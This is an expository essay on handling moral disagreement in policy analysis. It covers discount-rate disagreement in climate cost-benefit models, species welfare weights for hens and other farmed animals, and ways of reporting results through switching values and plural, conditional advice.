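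They describe the result as equitable and efficient, and hope that it will let researchers turn to empirical questions. Two features of the method weaken that hope. It merges views about ρ but leaves η open because, they argue, evidence from taxes, markets and surveys can help to estimate it, although the expert surveys found wide disagreement about η as well. The method also treats a moral view as if it were a personal taste. If someone holds that people in 2150 matter as much as people today, the planner gives that person a larger share of consumption in 2150, which is not what they were asking for.

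Equal weights do not give the two views equal influence over time. At η = 1, holders of the 0.1% view have half of the influence on the rate at the start, 80% after a century and 94% after two centuries. A supporter of 1.5% might accept this, because in their view the distant future matters little. But they might also point out that the parties were arguing about policy for those same two centuries.

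### Planners who might change their minds

Millner later proposed narrowing the disagreement without merging the views. He calls a planner *non-dogmatic* if she holds one moral position but allows that she may hold another in future, and takes the preferences of her future selves into account now. Jaakkola and Millner (2022), in *Nondogmatic Climate Policy*, write the value that a planner with position i gives to a plan as

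Vᵢ = Uᵢ + βᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼVⱼ′

Uᵢ is welfare in the current period, as the planner measures it, and βᵢ is her discount factor. Vⱼ′ is the value that a future self with position j would give to the rest of the plan, and wᵢⱼ is the probability that she will have moved to that position. A planner is dogmatic if she gives every change of view a probability of zero.

Jaakkola and Millner took the pairs of ρ and η from 173 economists in the survey by Drupp and his co-authors. They grouped the pairs into ten clusters and ran a simplified DICE once for each, giving full control to a planner who started from that cluster's position. The table gives the resulting social costs of carbon in 2015, in 2010 dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide.

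| Average time between changes of view | All ten planners | Narrowest interval with 90% of the economists |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | $3 to $459 | $13 to $459 |
| 40 years | $27 to $126 | $68 to $126 |
| 10 years | $46 to $96 | $76 to $96 |

One possible change every 40 years thus cuts the spread from $456 to $99, a factor of 4.6. Much of the reduction comes from a single planner, with ρ = 0.4% and η = 0.4, whose cost starts at $459. This planner represents the fourth-largest cluster, so its position is not a rare one.

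The planners converge because carbon dioxide does damage for centuries, and each planner expects to change views repeatedly over that time. Jaakkola and Millner prove that, under fairly general conditions, all non-dogmatic planners put the same value on payoffs in the very distant future. If consumption is growing, their common long-run rate combines the average ρ over time with the lowest η. This differs from Heal and Millner's rate, which falls to the lowest ρ. The planners still disagree about the next few decades, so their carbon costs are not identical.

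Several assumptions produce the fivefold reduction:

- When a planner changes her mind, she is more likely to adopt a position the more economists hold it, however far it is from her present one. A version in which she favours nearby positions gave similar results.
- The chance of a change stays the same forever, and nobody ever settles on a final view.
- Every planner draws her future views from the same survey. A survey of philosophers would pull all of them towards different costs.
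- The climate model has only one variable, cumulative emissions, and warming follows emissions at once.

The size of the reduction, and even its direction, depends on the case. Two dogmatic planners may agree on a carbon cost by accident, one through a high ρ and the other through a high η, and some humility can then make their figures differ. The dollar amounts also come from an older model. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, which presents results from the 2023 version of DICE, estimates the cost for 2020 at $50 a tonne on the best path and $66 on the baseline, in 2019 dollars.

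The moral assumption is more open to dispute than the modelling. A person who believes that ρ must be zero can admit that she may think otherwise in 2060 and still deny that this later opinion should count today. She might, for instance, expect political pressure to change her mind rather than a better argument. Jaakkola and Millner present non-dogmatism as a principle of humility, and someone who rejects the principle has no reason to accept the narrower range. Even for those who accept the principle, the highest carbon cost is still more than four times the lowest.

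### Keeping separate decisions consistent

The best argument for a single value is that governments make thousands of decisions in different offices. Suppose one department discounts at 1% and pays 60 units for a flood wall that prevents 100 units of damage in 50 years, because it values that benefit at 61 today. Another discounts at 5% and refuses to pay 10 for a drainage scheme that prevents the same amount of damage at the same date, because it values the benefit at less than 9. If the government had built the drainage scheme instead of the wall, it would have prevented the same damage and spent 50 units less now.

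Each decision is defensible at some rate between 1% and 7%, but no rate in that range supports both. An analyst who settles split verdicts one project at a time can therefore help produce a set of decisions that everyone should reject. Comparing whole packages of projects across the range avoids this and may be practical for a single department's budget. For a whole government, it is much easier to publish one value and tell everyone to use it.

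A published value can also change with the government. The official US carbon cost rose from $7 a ton or less in Trump's first term to $190 under Biden. The Cato Institute, an American think tank, attributes much of that increase to changes in the discount rate. A compromise that gave some weight to both sides might last longer, though the next administration could still change the weights.

A consistent approach can use different values for different quantities. Dutch guidelines for evaluating medical treatments discount costs at 4% a year and health at 1.5%, according to *Contributions of decision science to ethical priority-setting in climate and health research*. Postponing a programme by ten years then raises its measured health gain per euro by about 28%, because the discounted cost shrinks faster than the discounted benefit. This makes sense if the value of a year of healthy life rises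 relative to money by about 2.5% a year. Otherwise, using the two rates wrongly favours postponing every programme indefinitely.

### Keeping decisions consistent over time

A compromise value can make separate offices agree and still lead a government to contradict itself later. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) illustrates this with a couple, Constantine and Patience, who choose the option with the greatest combined welfare. Constantine values welfare on any day half as much as welfare the day before, and Patience values it 80% as much. They can each have 10 units of welfare today or 15 tomorrow. Taking the 10 today scores 10 + 10 = 20 and waiting scores 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5, so they take the 10.

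If both options come a day later, the scores become 10 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 13 and 15 × (0.25 + 0.64) = 13.35, so the couple plan to wait for the 15. When the day arrives, they face the original choice and take the 10. Neither would have changed plans alone, so the reversal comes from adding their preferences together.

The published version, *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), proves that whenever people's discount rates differ, every method of combining their utilities, not just adding them, will be time-inconsistent if it respects unanimous preferences and lets no one person dictate. Voting doesn't avoid the difficulty, because it can produce cycles in which each plan loses to another. In a laboratory experiment, Jackson and Yariv asked people to choose for others whose discount rates differed. Three quarters of the choosers were time-inconsistent in a way that favoured the present, and fewer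 than 2% were consistent.

Declining rates cause the same problem in public projects. Suppose a government uses the averaged schedule for 1% and 7% to assess a plan to spend 100 in 2076 for a benefit of 150 in 2096. In 2026, the cost has a present value of 32 and the benefit 38, so the government approves the plan. If officials in 2076 restart the schedule from that year, the cost is 100 and the benefit, now 20 years away, is worth 81. They cancel the plan, although neither the facts nor anyone's moral views have changed.

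In Weitzman's setting, a change of plan may be reasonable, because by 2076 people will have seen 50 years of returns on capital, and it is consistent to revise a plan in light of new evidence. This justification doesn't apply to moral disagreement, since the parties in 2076 may be divided exactly as they are now.

Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, found a way out. Jackson and Yariv's proof assumes that a group ranks future plans in the same way whatever the date, a property called time invariance. Without that assumption, a group can keep to its plans if the weight on each person changes over time in proportion to

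wᵢ · βᵢ^τ

where wᵢ is the person's initial weight, βᵢ is their yearly discount factor and τ is the number of years since the plan began. In the 2076 example, the weight on the 1% view would have grown from 50% to about 95%. The benefit would then be worth about 118 against a cost of 100, and officials would carry out the plan.

Consistency requires the impatient party to gradually lose influence. Millner and Heal defend this for a fixed group of people who judge the plan by their welfare over their whole lives. It is harder to defend across generations, since people in 2076 who favour 7% could ask why a formula from 2026 should leave them with 5% of the weight. Millner and Heal think time invariance may describe choices between generations more realistically.

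In an earlier working paper, *Discounting under Disagreement* (2013), Heal and Millner offered a weaker kind of stability. Their efficient plans are renegotiation-proof but not time-consistent. A later planner might want to change the plan, but any change would leave at least one member of the group worse off, and that member could object. This protects the plan only if the members have a right to object and are still there to use it.

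Analysts use declining rates despite these problems. *Weitzman discounting* (Pannell Discussions, 2019) recommends them for evaluations that cover 100 years or more, and recommends treating other uncertain inputs separately. In their review of discounting, Millner and Heal find that the various ways of combining moral views agree that long-run rates for safe benefits should be very low.

### Caution without a single rate

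Jackson and Yariv's result can also be a reason to keep the whole range, and Neyman (2026) cites it as one in *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*. He then asks whether one way of behaving can be nearly optimal for many time preferences at once. He studies stochastic games, in which each player's action affects both today's payoffs and the situation the players face next. Climate policy is one of his examples, since countries that cut emissions accept lower payoffs now and reduce the chance of a worse climate later.

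Neyman proves that, for two players with opposed interests and a finite number of situations and actions, a single strategy can be as near to optimal as required for every time preference in a set, if those preferences are close enough together. The strategy's payoffs also vary little across the set. The strategy may have to depend on the past, so that after a run of events that suited patient members of a group, for example, it partly compensates the impatient ones.

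The theorem helps a group whose members roughly agree, or a planner who cannot measure a rate exactly. It doesn't guarantee one good strategy for everyone whose rate is between 1% and 7%, because the permitted distance depends on the game and may be very small.

For wider disagreement, Dong-Xuan and Bich propose a rule they call *variational discounting*, which uses every discount rate but gives some more influence than others. The rule assigns each rate a number, which is low for a credible rate and high for a doubtful one. It adds that number to the project's value at that rate, and the project's score is the lowest of these sums.

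Suppose a project would change welfare, compared with current policy, by +8 at a rate of 1%, +2 at 3% and −3 at 7%. If the costs are 0, 0 and 4, the sums are 8, 2 and 1. The score is the lowest sum, 1, so the project goes ahead. If the cost of the 7% rate is only 2, the lowest sum is −1 and the project fails. A doubtful rate can therefore block a project only if the loss at that rate exceeds the rate's cost. Giving every listed rate a cost of zero turns the rule into ordinary maximin.

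Dong-Xuan and Bich show that a decision maker who follows the experts whenever they are unanimous will consider only the rates they recommend. The costs then represent her confidence in each expert. She still has to choose the costs, and a cost of 4 is meaningful only if the parties can compare welfare across views. Dong-Xuan and Bich acknowledge that the rule is also time-inconsistent.

### Expected moral value and Manski's objection

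Philosophers have a version of this compromise that applies to any moral parameter. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord argue that someone unsure which moral theory is true should, where the theories allow it, choose the option with the highest expected moral value. She multiplies the value each theory gives an option by her confidence in that theory, then adds the results. If she is equally confident in discount rates of 1% and 7%, and thinks one unit today matters equally on both views, this is the same as averaging the discount factors.

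The approach uses more information than most of the rules for choosing over a range, because it takes account of how confident someone is in each view and how much is at stake on it. With fixed units, its ranking of two options also never depends on a third. But it needs a common unit for the theories, and the choice between year 0 and year 100 cast doubt on whether there is one. For theories that lack a common unit, MacAskill and his co-authors suggest rescaling each theory's scores so that they have the same variance. This treats the theories equally in one sense, but it also rules out by assumption that much more is at stake on one theory than on another.

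An unlikely view can also dominate the expected value when its stakes are high. A yearly gain that lasts forever has infinite value at ρ = 0, so any nonzero confidence in that rate makes the expected value infinite. This is an extreme case of an averaged rate falling to the lowest rate in the group.

Averaging requires a probability or weight for each view. Manski, who joined DeCanio and Sanstad in arguing against picking any single discount rate, doubts that planners facing deep uncertainty can supply these credibly. The seemingly precise rate of 1.7% depends entirely on giving 1% and 7% equal weight.

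Manski's own method, minimax regret, also led to a policy designed for a single rate, 2%. But that rate was a result of analyzing climate policies rather than an input to the analysis, so it gives a government no reason to use 2% when it evaluates a hospital. Someone who needs one value for many unrelated decisions can't get it from minimax regret, and has to choose weights, defend them, and show how much the compromise value changes when the weights change.

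## Comparing animal and human welfare over a range of species weights

Few moral parameters have a wider range than the weight of a chicken's welfare relative to a human's. In *Animal welfare in non-anthropocentric cost-benefit analysis and social welfare functions*, Dusel and Wieck (2025) reviewed attempts to include animals' own welfare in policy evaluations and compared several published estimates of this weight. The estimates range from about 0.000003 to 0.869, which is nearly 300,000 times as large. A compromise between them would mean little, but an analyst can still find out which decisions depend on the weight.

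### How Rethink Priorities estimated welfare ranges

The most detailed estimates come from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charities and donors. Its Moral Weight Project, which began in 2021, estimated welfare ranges for 11 farmed species, from pigs to silkworms. Nobody can directly measure the intensity of an animal's pleasures and pains, so the team looked for traits that might indicate it.

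The team started from theories about what pleasant and unpleasant experiences are for. These experiences may guide what an animal seeks and avoids, help it learn, or give it a common scale for comparing options. On each theory, an animal that has richer emotions, or represents the world and makes decisions in more complex ways, might have more intense experiences. The team therefore searched the scientific literature for evidence of about a hundred traits, such as parental care and the ability to stop a behaviour that no longer brings a reward. Reviewers rated how likely each species was to have each trait, or marked the answer as unknown.

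The project then used several models to turn the evidence into welfare ranges. Its later book combines three models, which Brobin (2026) outlines in *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*. A commenter on another forum post, *Is RP's Moral Weights Project too animal friendly*, quotes the confidence level given for each model in the book.

| Model | How it sets the welfare range | Confidence |
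|---|---|---|
| Simple additive | Counts how many of 48 traits the animal has | 60% |
| Neurophysiological | Combines the number and density of neurons | 30% |
| Equality | Gives every species the same range | 10% |

Rethink left the equality model out of its first published estimates because critics could have accused the team of rigging the results in animals' favour.

The team simulated the models many times. In a simplified example, an animal definitely has four of ten traits, has a 50% chance of having each of four more, and lacks the other two. Each run assigns the uncertain traits at random, so the animal scores between 4 and 8, and usually about 6. Together, the runs produce a distribution of scores instead of a single number.

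Rethink then adjusted its estimates in two ways. Some animals can see a light flicker at speeds where humans see a steady glow, which may mean that they have more experience per second. Rethink gave this idea partial credence, which is why some estimates are higher than a human's. It also adjusted each estimate for the probability that the species is sentient, meaning that it can have experiences that feel good or bad.

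| Species | 5th percentile | 50th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 |
| Shrimp | 0 | 0.031 | 1.149 |

On a scale where a human's welfare range is 1, half of the simulated results for chickens were below 0.332, and one in twenty was below 0.002. Rethink calls the estimates placeholders but thinks they are the best available.

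### From a welfare range to a moral weight

A welfare range only describes how good or bad an animal's experiences can be. Rethink Priorities' *An Introduction to the Moral Weight Project* lists four assumptions that turn it into a moral weight:

- Utilitarianism: people ought to maximise expected welfare.
- Hedonism: only experiences that feel good or bad affect welfare.
- Valence symmetry: a pleasure and a pain of equal intensity affect welfare equally, in opposite directions.
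- Unitarianism: equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them.

Even with these assumptions, a weight of 0.332 compares intensities at a single time, so it does not mean that three chickens are worth one person. An analyst still has to include how long the effect lasts and how much of the animal's welfare range it covers.

The choice of unit can also change the result. Charities often measure benefits in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), where averting one DALY saves a year of healthy human life. Suppose a chicken's welfare range is a tenth of a human's. If human welfare runs from −50 to 50, the chicken's runs from −5 to 5. Suppose also that moving the chicken out of a cage raises its welfare from −2.5 to −1.25, a gain of 1.25 points a year. A healthy human year is worth 50 points, so the move averts 0.025 DALYs. But the DALY system assumes that no human state is worse than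 death. If human welfare therefore runs from 0 to 100, a healthy year is worth 100 points and the same move averts only 0.0125 DALYs. Rethink has published both answers, in different posts. Measuring both species in full welfare ranges avoids the problem.

### An invented choice between hens and humans

Suppose a charity can afford one of two programmes. The human programme yields 10 units, where a unit is a human's full welfare range for a year. The hen programme improves 500 hen-years by a fifth of a hen's welfare range, a gain of 500 × 0.2 = 100 full hen ranges for a year. If w is the species weight for hens, the hen programme is worth 100w units. The programmes tie when 100w = 10, so the switching weight is 0.10.

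The table applies the chicken weights that Dusel and Wieck collected. The human programme is worth 10 in every row.

| Weight | Basis | Hen programme | Better programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | Neurons, lowest version | 0.0003 | Human |
| 0.0017 | Neurons, middle version | 0.17 | Human |
| 0.002 | Rethink, 5th percentile | 0.2 | Human |
| 0.0035 | Neurons in the cortex | 0.35 | Human |
| 0.017 | Neurons, highest version | 1.7 | Human |
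| 0.332 | Rethink, median | 33.2 | Hen |
| 0.869 | Rethink, 95th percentile | 86.9 | Hen |

Which programme does more good depends on the species weight. At Rethink's median, the hen programme does more than three times as much good as the human programme, but at the 5th percentile the human programme does 50 times as much as the hen programme. The human programme also does more good under every weight based on neuron counts.

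In its general conclusions, Rethink is 65% confident that, assuming hedonism and sentience, the farmed vertebrates it studied have welfare ranges within a factor of ten of a human's. The switching weight of 0.10 is exactly at that limit, so someone who accepts both assumptions and shares Rethink's confidence could still think there is up to about a one-in-three chance that the human programme is better.

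Averaging the weights would hide the split, and the result would depend on the unit, as it did for minimax regret. With equal confidence in weights of 0.002 and 0.869, the hen programme is worth about 44 human ranges on average, against 10 for the human programme. Measured in hen ranges, the human programme is worth about 2,500 on average, against 100 for the hen programme. This is a version of the two-envelopes problem from probability theory, and *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights* examines whether it affects Rethink's estimates. One argument for using human units is that people know human pain at first hand and are unsure only about the hen's. That argument has some force when the uncertainty is about what hens feel, but much less when the parties disagree about how much hens matter.

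The switching weight also depends on other inputs. If the programme improved the hens' lives by 5% of their range instead of 20%, the switching weight would be 0.40, and the human programme would be better even at Rethink's median. Rethink did not estimate how much particular reforms improve animals' lives, so an analyst needs separate evidence for that.

Separating the probability of sentience from the size of the range also helps, because evidence bears on them differently. A person who thinks hens have a 30% chance of being sentient should choose the hen programme only if a sentient hen's range is more than a third of a human's (0.3 × 0.33 ≈ 0.10). Rethink sees no good argument for giving chickens less than a 30% chance.

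### When the weight cancels

Suppose the charity has already decided to help hens and is choosing between two programmes that cost the same. Programme A improves 500 hen-years by 20% of a hen's welfare range, and programme B improves 2,000 hen-years by 4%. If hens have weight w, A is worth 100w and B is worth 80w. A is worth 25% more at any weight above zero, so people whose weights for hens differ by a factor of 300,000 can still agree to prefer it. At a weight of zero, both programmes are worth nothing.

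The weight cancels only if the programmes affect no one but hens. If programme B also gave people one unit of welfare, it would be worth 80w + 1, and programme A would be better only at weights above 0.05.

Comparing two species requires the ratio of their weights. Suppose a pig programme yields 300 pig welfare ranges for a year and a hen programme yields 100 hen welfare ranges. The pig programme does more good if a pig's weight is more than a third of a hen's. Rethink is 70% confident, assuming hedonism and that the animals are sentient, that none of the farmed vertebrates it studied has a welfare range more than twice as large as another's. If so, the ratio of a pig's weight to a hen's is between a half and 2, and the pig programme does more good at any ratio within those bounds.

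Dividing the percentiles in the earlier table gives a far wider range, from about 1/170 (0.005/0.869) to more than 500 (1.031/0.002). But hardly anyone would defend those extremes, because someone who doubts that chickens feel much will usually have similar doubts about pigs.

### Views outside the percentiles

Rethink's percentiles describe uncertainty among people who accept its assumptions. Someone who rejects those assumptions may accept the same facts about chickens and still defend a weight outside the range.

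A person who rejects unitarianism may think that a human's pain matters more than an equally intense pain in a hen. If they count the hen's pain at less than 30% of the human's, they should choose the human programme even at Rethink's median, because 0.332 × 0.3 is just below 0.10. Rethink considers this view very hard to defend, but many people hold it, and some give the hen's pain no weight at all.

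Some views imply weights above the 95th percentile. According to Dusel and Wieck, the philosopher Tatjana Višak argues that if welfare means getting what one prefers, it should have the same range in every species. A chicken would then have a weight of 1. A person who believes that hens have a right not to live in cages may reject every weight.

The analyst should therefore run weights of zero and 1 alongside the percentiles. Tools for donors can leave out these weights. Marcus Davis, chief executive of Rethink Priorities, agreed that its Donor Compass quiz might benefit from more low weights for animals. He said the team had kept the quiz simple after feedback from early testers, and he directed people with detailed views on animal weights to its advanced mode.

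### Criticisms and replies

In June 2026, Brobin argued that people should have very little confidence in Rethink's estimates. He mainly criticised the count of traits. A species may score low because nobody has studied whether it has a trait. The count also treats traits as present or absent, so shrimp and bonobos both qualify as "social" although bonobos probably have far more complex social lives. A list of 5,000 narrow traits might favour cognitively sophisticated animals much more than a list of 48. Some traits also may not make experiences more intense. Anxiety, for example, might crowd out other feelings without making the worst moments worse.

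The philosopher Bob Fischer, who wrote up the project for Rethink, replied the next day that he agreed with all these limitations. He added that more research would probably raise the estimates for fish and flies, while measuring traits by degree would lower some estimates. He called the models toy models that nobody should trust on their own, and wrote that he had "never taken the precise numbers all that seriously". But he thought the alternatives also deserved little confidence.

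Fischer's defence depends on where the burden of proof lies. He thinks that if hedonism is true, species probably differ little in how intensely they can feel, and that researchers should not assume differences they cannot justify. In *New Open Access Book*, he puts the main result more cautiously, saying that many farmed animals can probably feel pains not much less intense than a human's. A critic who thinks similarity also needs evidence could start from a lower weight and keep it, because there is so little evidence about intensity.

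Dusel and Wieck report a different objection, which is that a missing trait may not matter in the same way to every species. A solitary animal presumably doesn't suffer from lacking romantic love, and a dog might consider the human sense of smell seriously deficient. They also note Fischer's concession that the method may measure the variety of an animal's feelings instead of their intensity. Neuron counts are no more reliable, since many neurons may have nothing to do with feeling, and even researchers who use the counts acknowledge major deficiencies. So the very low weights in the table also rest on weak evidence.

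Vasco Grilo, commenting on Brobin's post, found that raising an animal's neuron count, as a fraction of a human's, to the power of 0.188 reproduces the book's estimates fairly well. He considers powers from 0 to 2 reasonable. For an animal with 1/400 of a human's neurons, a power of 0.188 gives a weight of about 0.32, while a power of 1 gives 0.0025 and a power of 2 gives 0.000006. In the hen example, the verdict would change at a power of about 0.38. The choice of power, which nobody knows how to measure, can therefore account for almost all the disagreement in the table.

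The average weight also depends on the confidence placed in each model. If an animal is certainly sentient, the 10% placed on the equality model adds 0.10 to its average weight, whatever the other models' estimates. The commenter who quoted the percentages called them close to arbitrary and observed that people rarely give a model a tiny share when they can't tell how likely it is. Fischer answered a related criticism by pointing out that even a 20% credence that animals have no welfare range at all would not cut the estimates tenfold. That is correct, but it shows how averaging can keep a weight fairly high when one model's estimate is very high.

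Others object that the results are too favourable to animals. In *Don't Balk at Animal-friendly Results*, Fischer considers the extreme case in which chickens and humans have equal welfare ranges, and Rethink holds that this result alone would not be a good reason to reject the assumptions. Intuitions about animals' feelings may be unreliable. But Rethink also found some of its own results implausible, such as the higher median for bees than for salmon, and let them stand because it had no principled way to correct them.

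Some of these criticisms can be tested on the hen example. Rethink accepts that studies rarely report the absence of a trait in an animal, and that this might justify reducing its estimates by 25% to 50%. It also says that rejecting hedonism might reduce them by about two thirds.

| Change to the median chicken estimate | Weight | Hen programme | Human programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.332 | 33 | 10 |
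| Halve it for missing negative results | 0.166 | 17 | 10 |
| Cut it by two thirds for rejecting hedonism | 0.111 | 11 | 10 |
| Make both changes | 0.055 | 5.5 | 10 |

The hens still win after either correction alone, but not after both.

### When a verdict survives a much lower weight

With a larger hen programme, people can disagree more about the species weight and still favour the same option. If the programme covered 50,000 hen-years instead of 500, the switching weight would fall to 0.001, and the programme would be the better choice at every weight in the earlier table except the lowest.

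*Is RP's Moral Weights Project too animal friendly* identified four decisions by Rethink Priorities that had favoured animals, some by a factor of ten or more. A commenter then ran a test of this kind on real charities, combining the post's suggested corrections into a single reduction of the welfare ranges to about 0.26% of Rethink's figures. On the commenter's estimates, campaigns for better chicken welfare fell from about 1,500 times as cost-effective as the charities recommended by GiveWell, which specialises in global health, to about four times. A project to stun shrimp before slaughter fell from 43,500 times to 112 times.

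If the commenter's chicken estimate used the median of 0.332, the switching weight would be about 0.0002, and the campaigns would win at every weight in the table except 0.000003. This result depends on one person's estimates of what the campaigns achieve, and any error in them would change the switching weight proportionally. Still, the median matters less for these campaigns than for the invented programme, because a critic would have to defend a weight more than a thousand times lower than the median or show that the campaigns achieve much less than the commenter believes.

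### A published policy analysis

*Monetizing the externalities of animal agriculture* (Kuruc and McFadden, 2023) calculates the social cost of eating meat with a variable weight on animal welfare. It adds farmed animals' welfare to a version of DICE that includes livestock and their greenhouse gases. Total welfare is the sum over all people and farmed animals, with each animal's welfare multiplied by the weight θ. In the main run θ is 1, so equal experiences count equally whether a human or an animal has them.

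They also had to decide how good a farmed animal's life is. They assumed that a human life on $1.90 a day is neither better nor worse than not existing, and that a factory-farmed animal's life is as bad as a human life on $1.00 a day, a figure they call arbitrary. To support the broader claim that factory-farmed animals' lives are worse than not existing, they cite a survey in which most students, philosophers, activists and even farmers judged that intensively reared chickens do not have lives worth living.

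On these assumptions, the meat in an average American's diet imposes costs of $122,837 a year, of which $47 comes from climate change. The cost per serving (20 grams of protein) differs greatly between meats.

| | Beef | Pork | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of animal life per serving | 0.0017 | 0.0010 | 0.0103 |
| Animal welfare cost | $56.14 | $32.76 | $325.34 |
| Climate cost | $0.17 | $0.03 | $0.01 |

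Chicken ranks worst because each bird provides so little meat. A serving of chicken takes about six times as many years of animal life as a serving of beef. People who replace beef with chicken to protect the climate may therefore do more harm overall.

Kuruc and McFadden tested this result by lowering θ, the weight on animal welfare, and raising the social cost of carbon together. Beef and chicken rank equally when θ is 0.01 and the social cost is about $1,000 per ton of carbon dioxide, or when θ is 0.05 and the cost is about $7,000. Commonly cited estimates at the time were between $30 and $60, so Kuruc and McFadden concluded that both values would have to change drastically to reverse the ranking.

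The costs per serving imply that a low enough weight would by itself reverse the ranking of the two meats. They tie when 56.14θ + 0.17 = 325.34θ + 0.01, which gives a switching weight of about 0.0006. This calculation is not in the paper. Most of the chicken weights in the earlier table are above 0.0006, but the lowest is far below it.

Using a single θ also gives cattle and chickens the same weight. If the weight for cattle were more than 5.8 times the weight for chickens (325.34/56.14), beef would be worse even without any climate cost. Kuruc and McFadden acknowledge that cattle might have worse experiences than chickens, but report that most researchers believe beef cattle live better. An analyst who scales weights by neuron counts should use a separate weight for each species before accepting the ranking.

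Varying the species weight θ over positive values cannot show whether farming is good or bad for these animals, because a loss multiplied by a positive number is still a loss. The answer depends on the assumed quality of their lives. If each animal's life is equivalent to $1.00 a day, the best policy in the model cuts production of all three meats by 45%. At $1.80 it cuts production by 10%, and above a switching value of $1.90 it increases production. Kuruc and McFadden put little trust in that last result because they believe their method leaves out other moral objections to farming.

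In *Monetizing Animal Welfare Impacts for Benefit–Cost Analysis*, Budolfson, Espinosa and colleagues (2024) propose measuring effects on animals in quality-adjusted life years suited to each species and then converting them to money. Governments have mostly avoided this conversion. Dusel and Wieck found that European and British evaluations of animal welfare policies describe or count the effects on animals without pricing them from the animals' point of view, and often report the cost per animal.

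Reporting the cost per animal lets readers apply their own weights. Suppose a rule costs £2 per hen-year and improves a hen's life by a fifth of its welfare range. A gain of one full hen welfare range for a year then costs £10, and the human equivalent costs £10/w, where w is the hen's weight relative to a human. The human equivalent costs about £30 at Rethink's median weight, £5,000 at its 5th percentile and more than £3 million at the lowest weight based on neurons. An official who would pay £20,000 for the same gain in human welfare should support the rule at any weight above 0.0005.

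## Reporting results over a range

The official in the hen example only needs to know that the rule is worth supporting if a hen's welfare counts for more than 0.0005 of a human's. Few decisions can be summarized that briefly, but a good report comes as close as the analysis allows and gives readers enough detail to check the summary.

### What a usable report contains

Consider the council's flood schemes again, this time including the plan to install pumps and reserve land for a wall.

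| Scheme | 1% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea wall | 90 | 40 | 15 |
| Pumps with reserved land | 88 | 42 | 31 |
| Raised houses | 80 | 39 | 25 |
| Pumps alone | 50 | 38 | 30 |
| Embankment | 80 | 35 | 10 |

The council's analyst might summarise the results like this:

> The sea wall is the best choice at discount rates of about 2% or less, and the pumps with reserved land are best at higher rates. The pumps with reserved land also beat the other three schemes at every rate tested. Choosing them over the wall loses 2 units if the right rate is 1%, while choosing the wall over them loses 16 if it is 5%. The council tested 1% because a residents' group wants later generations to count almost equally, 3% because national guidance uses it, and 5% because the council's investments earn that much.

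The summary starts with the conditional advice, since many people will read nothing else. The switching value of 2% is an estimate. The wall leads by 2 units at 1% and trails by 2 at 3%, so the tie probably falls about halfway between. The analyst should run the model at several rates near 2% before publishing the figure.

The analysis rules out three of the five schemes, so people who disagree about discounting can stop arguing about those three. A report should name the rejected schemes as well as count them, because an analyst could raise the share rejected from 60% to 80% by adding five hopeless schemes.

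Residents may not know their own discount rate, so the analyst can restate the condition in terms they can judge. The wall is the better choice if they think preventing £100 of damage in 50 years is worth spending at least £37 today (100/1.02⁵⁰).

### One finding in four formats

The project that costs 100 now and returns 500 in 40 years is worth funding at the lower discount rates between 1% and 7%, but not at the higher ones. An analyst could report this result in four ways.

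The *point estimate* "the project has a net value of 53" is correct at 3%, but readers can't tell from it that the analyst chose 3%, or that the project loses 67 at 7%.

A *low-central-high table* gives three results.

| | Low rate (1%) | Central rate (3%) | High rate (7%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net value | +236 | +53 | −67 |

Readers know that the verdict changes somewhere between 3% and 7%, but a person who accepts a 4% rate still doesn't know what to choose. The word "central" also makes 3% look like the most reasonable rate, when it may only be the middle one. Better column labels would name the people who defend each rate.

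A report can give a *switching value*, as in "choose the project if your discount rate is below 4.1%". Anyone with a discount rate can use this sentence, but it leaves out the stakes, which are far higher at a rate of 1% than at 4%.

A *map over two parameters* separates ρ from η. This one assumes growth of 2%.

| | η = 1 | η = 1.5 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0 | +126 | +53 | +4 |
| ρ = 1% | +53 | +4 | −29 |
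| ρ = 2% | +4 | −29 | −51 |
| ρ = 3% | −29 | −51 | −67 |

Stern's values are close to the top left cell and Nordhaus's original ones are in the bottom left. The map gives every cell the same space, whether hundreds of people hold that view or nobody does. The map also assumes a single growth forecast. If growth were 1%, someone with ρ = 2% and η = 2 would discount at 4% instead of 6% and should accept the project.

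For most decisions, the main text needs the switching value and the results at both ends of the range. The map can go in an annex for readers who want to find their own position.

### Plural and conditional advice

In a 2010 article in *Nature*, the science policy researcher Andy Stirling argued that when knowledge is incomplete or contested, experts should resist pressure to give a single definitive answer. Their advice should be *plural*, setting out each reasonable answer, and *conditional*, stating the assumptions and values behind each one. He gave the example of 63 peer-reviewed studies of the risks of energy technologies. Individual studies reported fairly narrow ranges, but they disagreed so widely with each other that a government could have found support for almost any ranking of the technologies.

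His argument is also about responsibility. If an expert gives one number, the minister can claim to have followed the science. If the expert gives two answers and explains which value judgement makes them differ, the minister has to choose one and defend that choice.

Saltelli, Kuc-Czarnecka and colleagues (2023), in *Impact assessment culture in the European Union*, draw on Stirling's later work to make a similar case about the European Commission's evaluations of proposed laws. They object to using techniques "routinely presented as neutral" to settle conflicts in which no party is neutral. They want the Commission to test its evidence against everyone with a material or moral interest in the issue. They also note that the European Parliament and the Council usually amend a proposal, while the Commission normally doesn't update its assessment. A single net benefit figure is then out of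 date by the time the law passes. If the assessment included the formula and the switching values, readers could work out the effect of an amendment themselves.

Ottmar Edenhofer and Martin Kowarsch proposed a broader format in 2015. Edenhofer had co-chaired the working group on cutting emissions for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. Under their proposal, researchers writing an assessment would describe several complete policy paths, each with its goals, means, side effects and the value judgements it depends on, and policymakers would choose among them.

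They start from the view that people can't judge a goal properly until they know what reaching it involves. Someone might support a strict temperature limit, then learn that one path to it would use farmland for energy crops and raise food prices. That person could then support a different limit or look for another path. A switching value for ρ would not reveal this problem, because it depends only on the options' totals. But mapping whole paths takes far more work, and the researchers still decide which paths to map.

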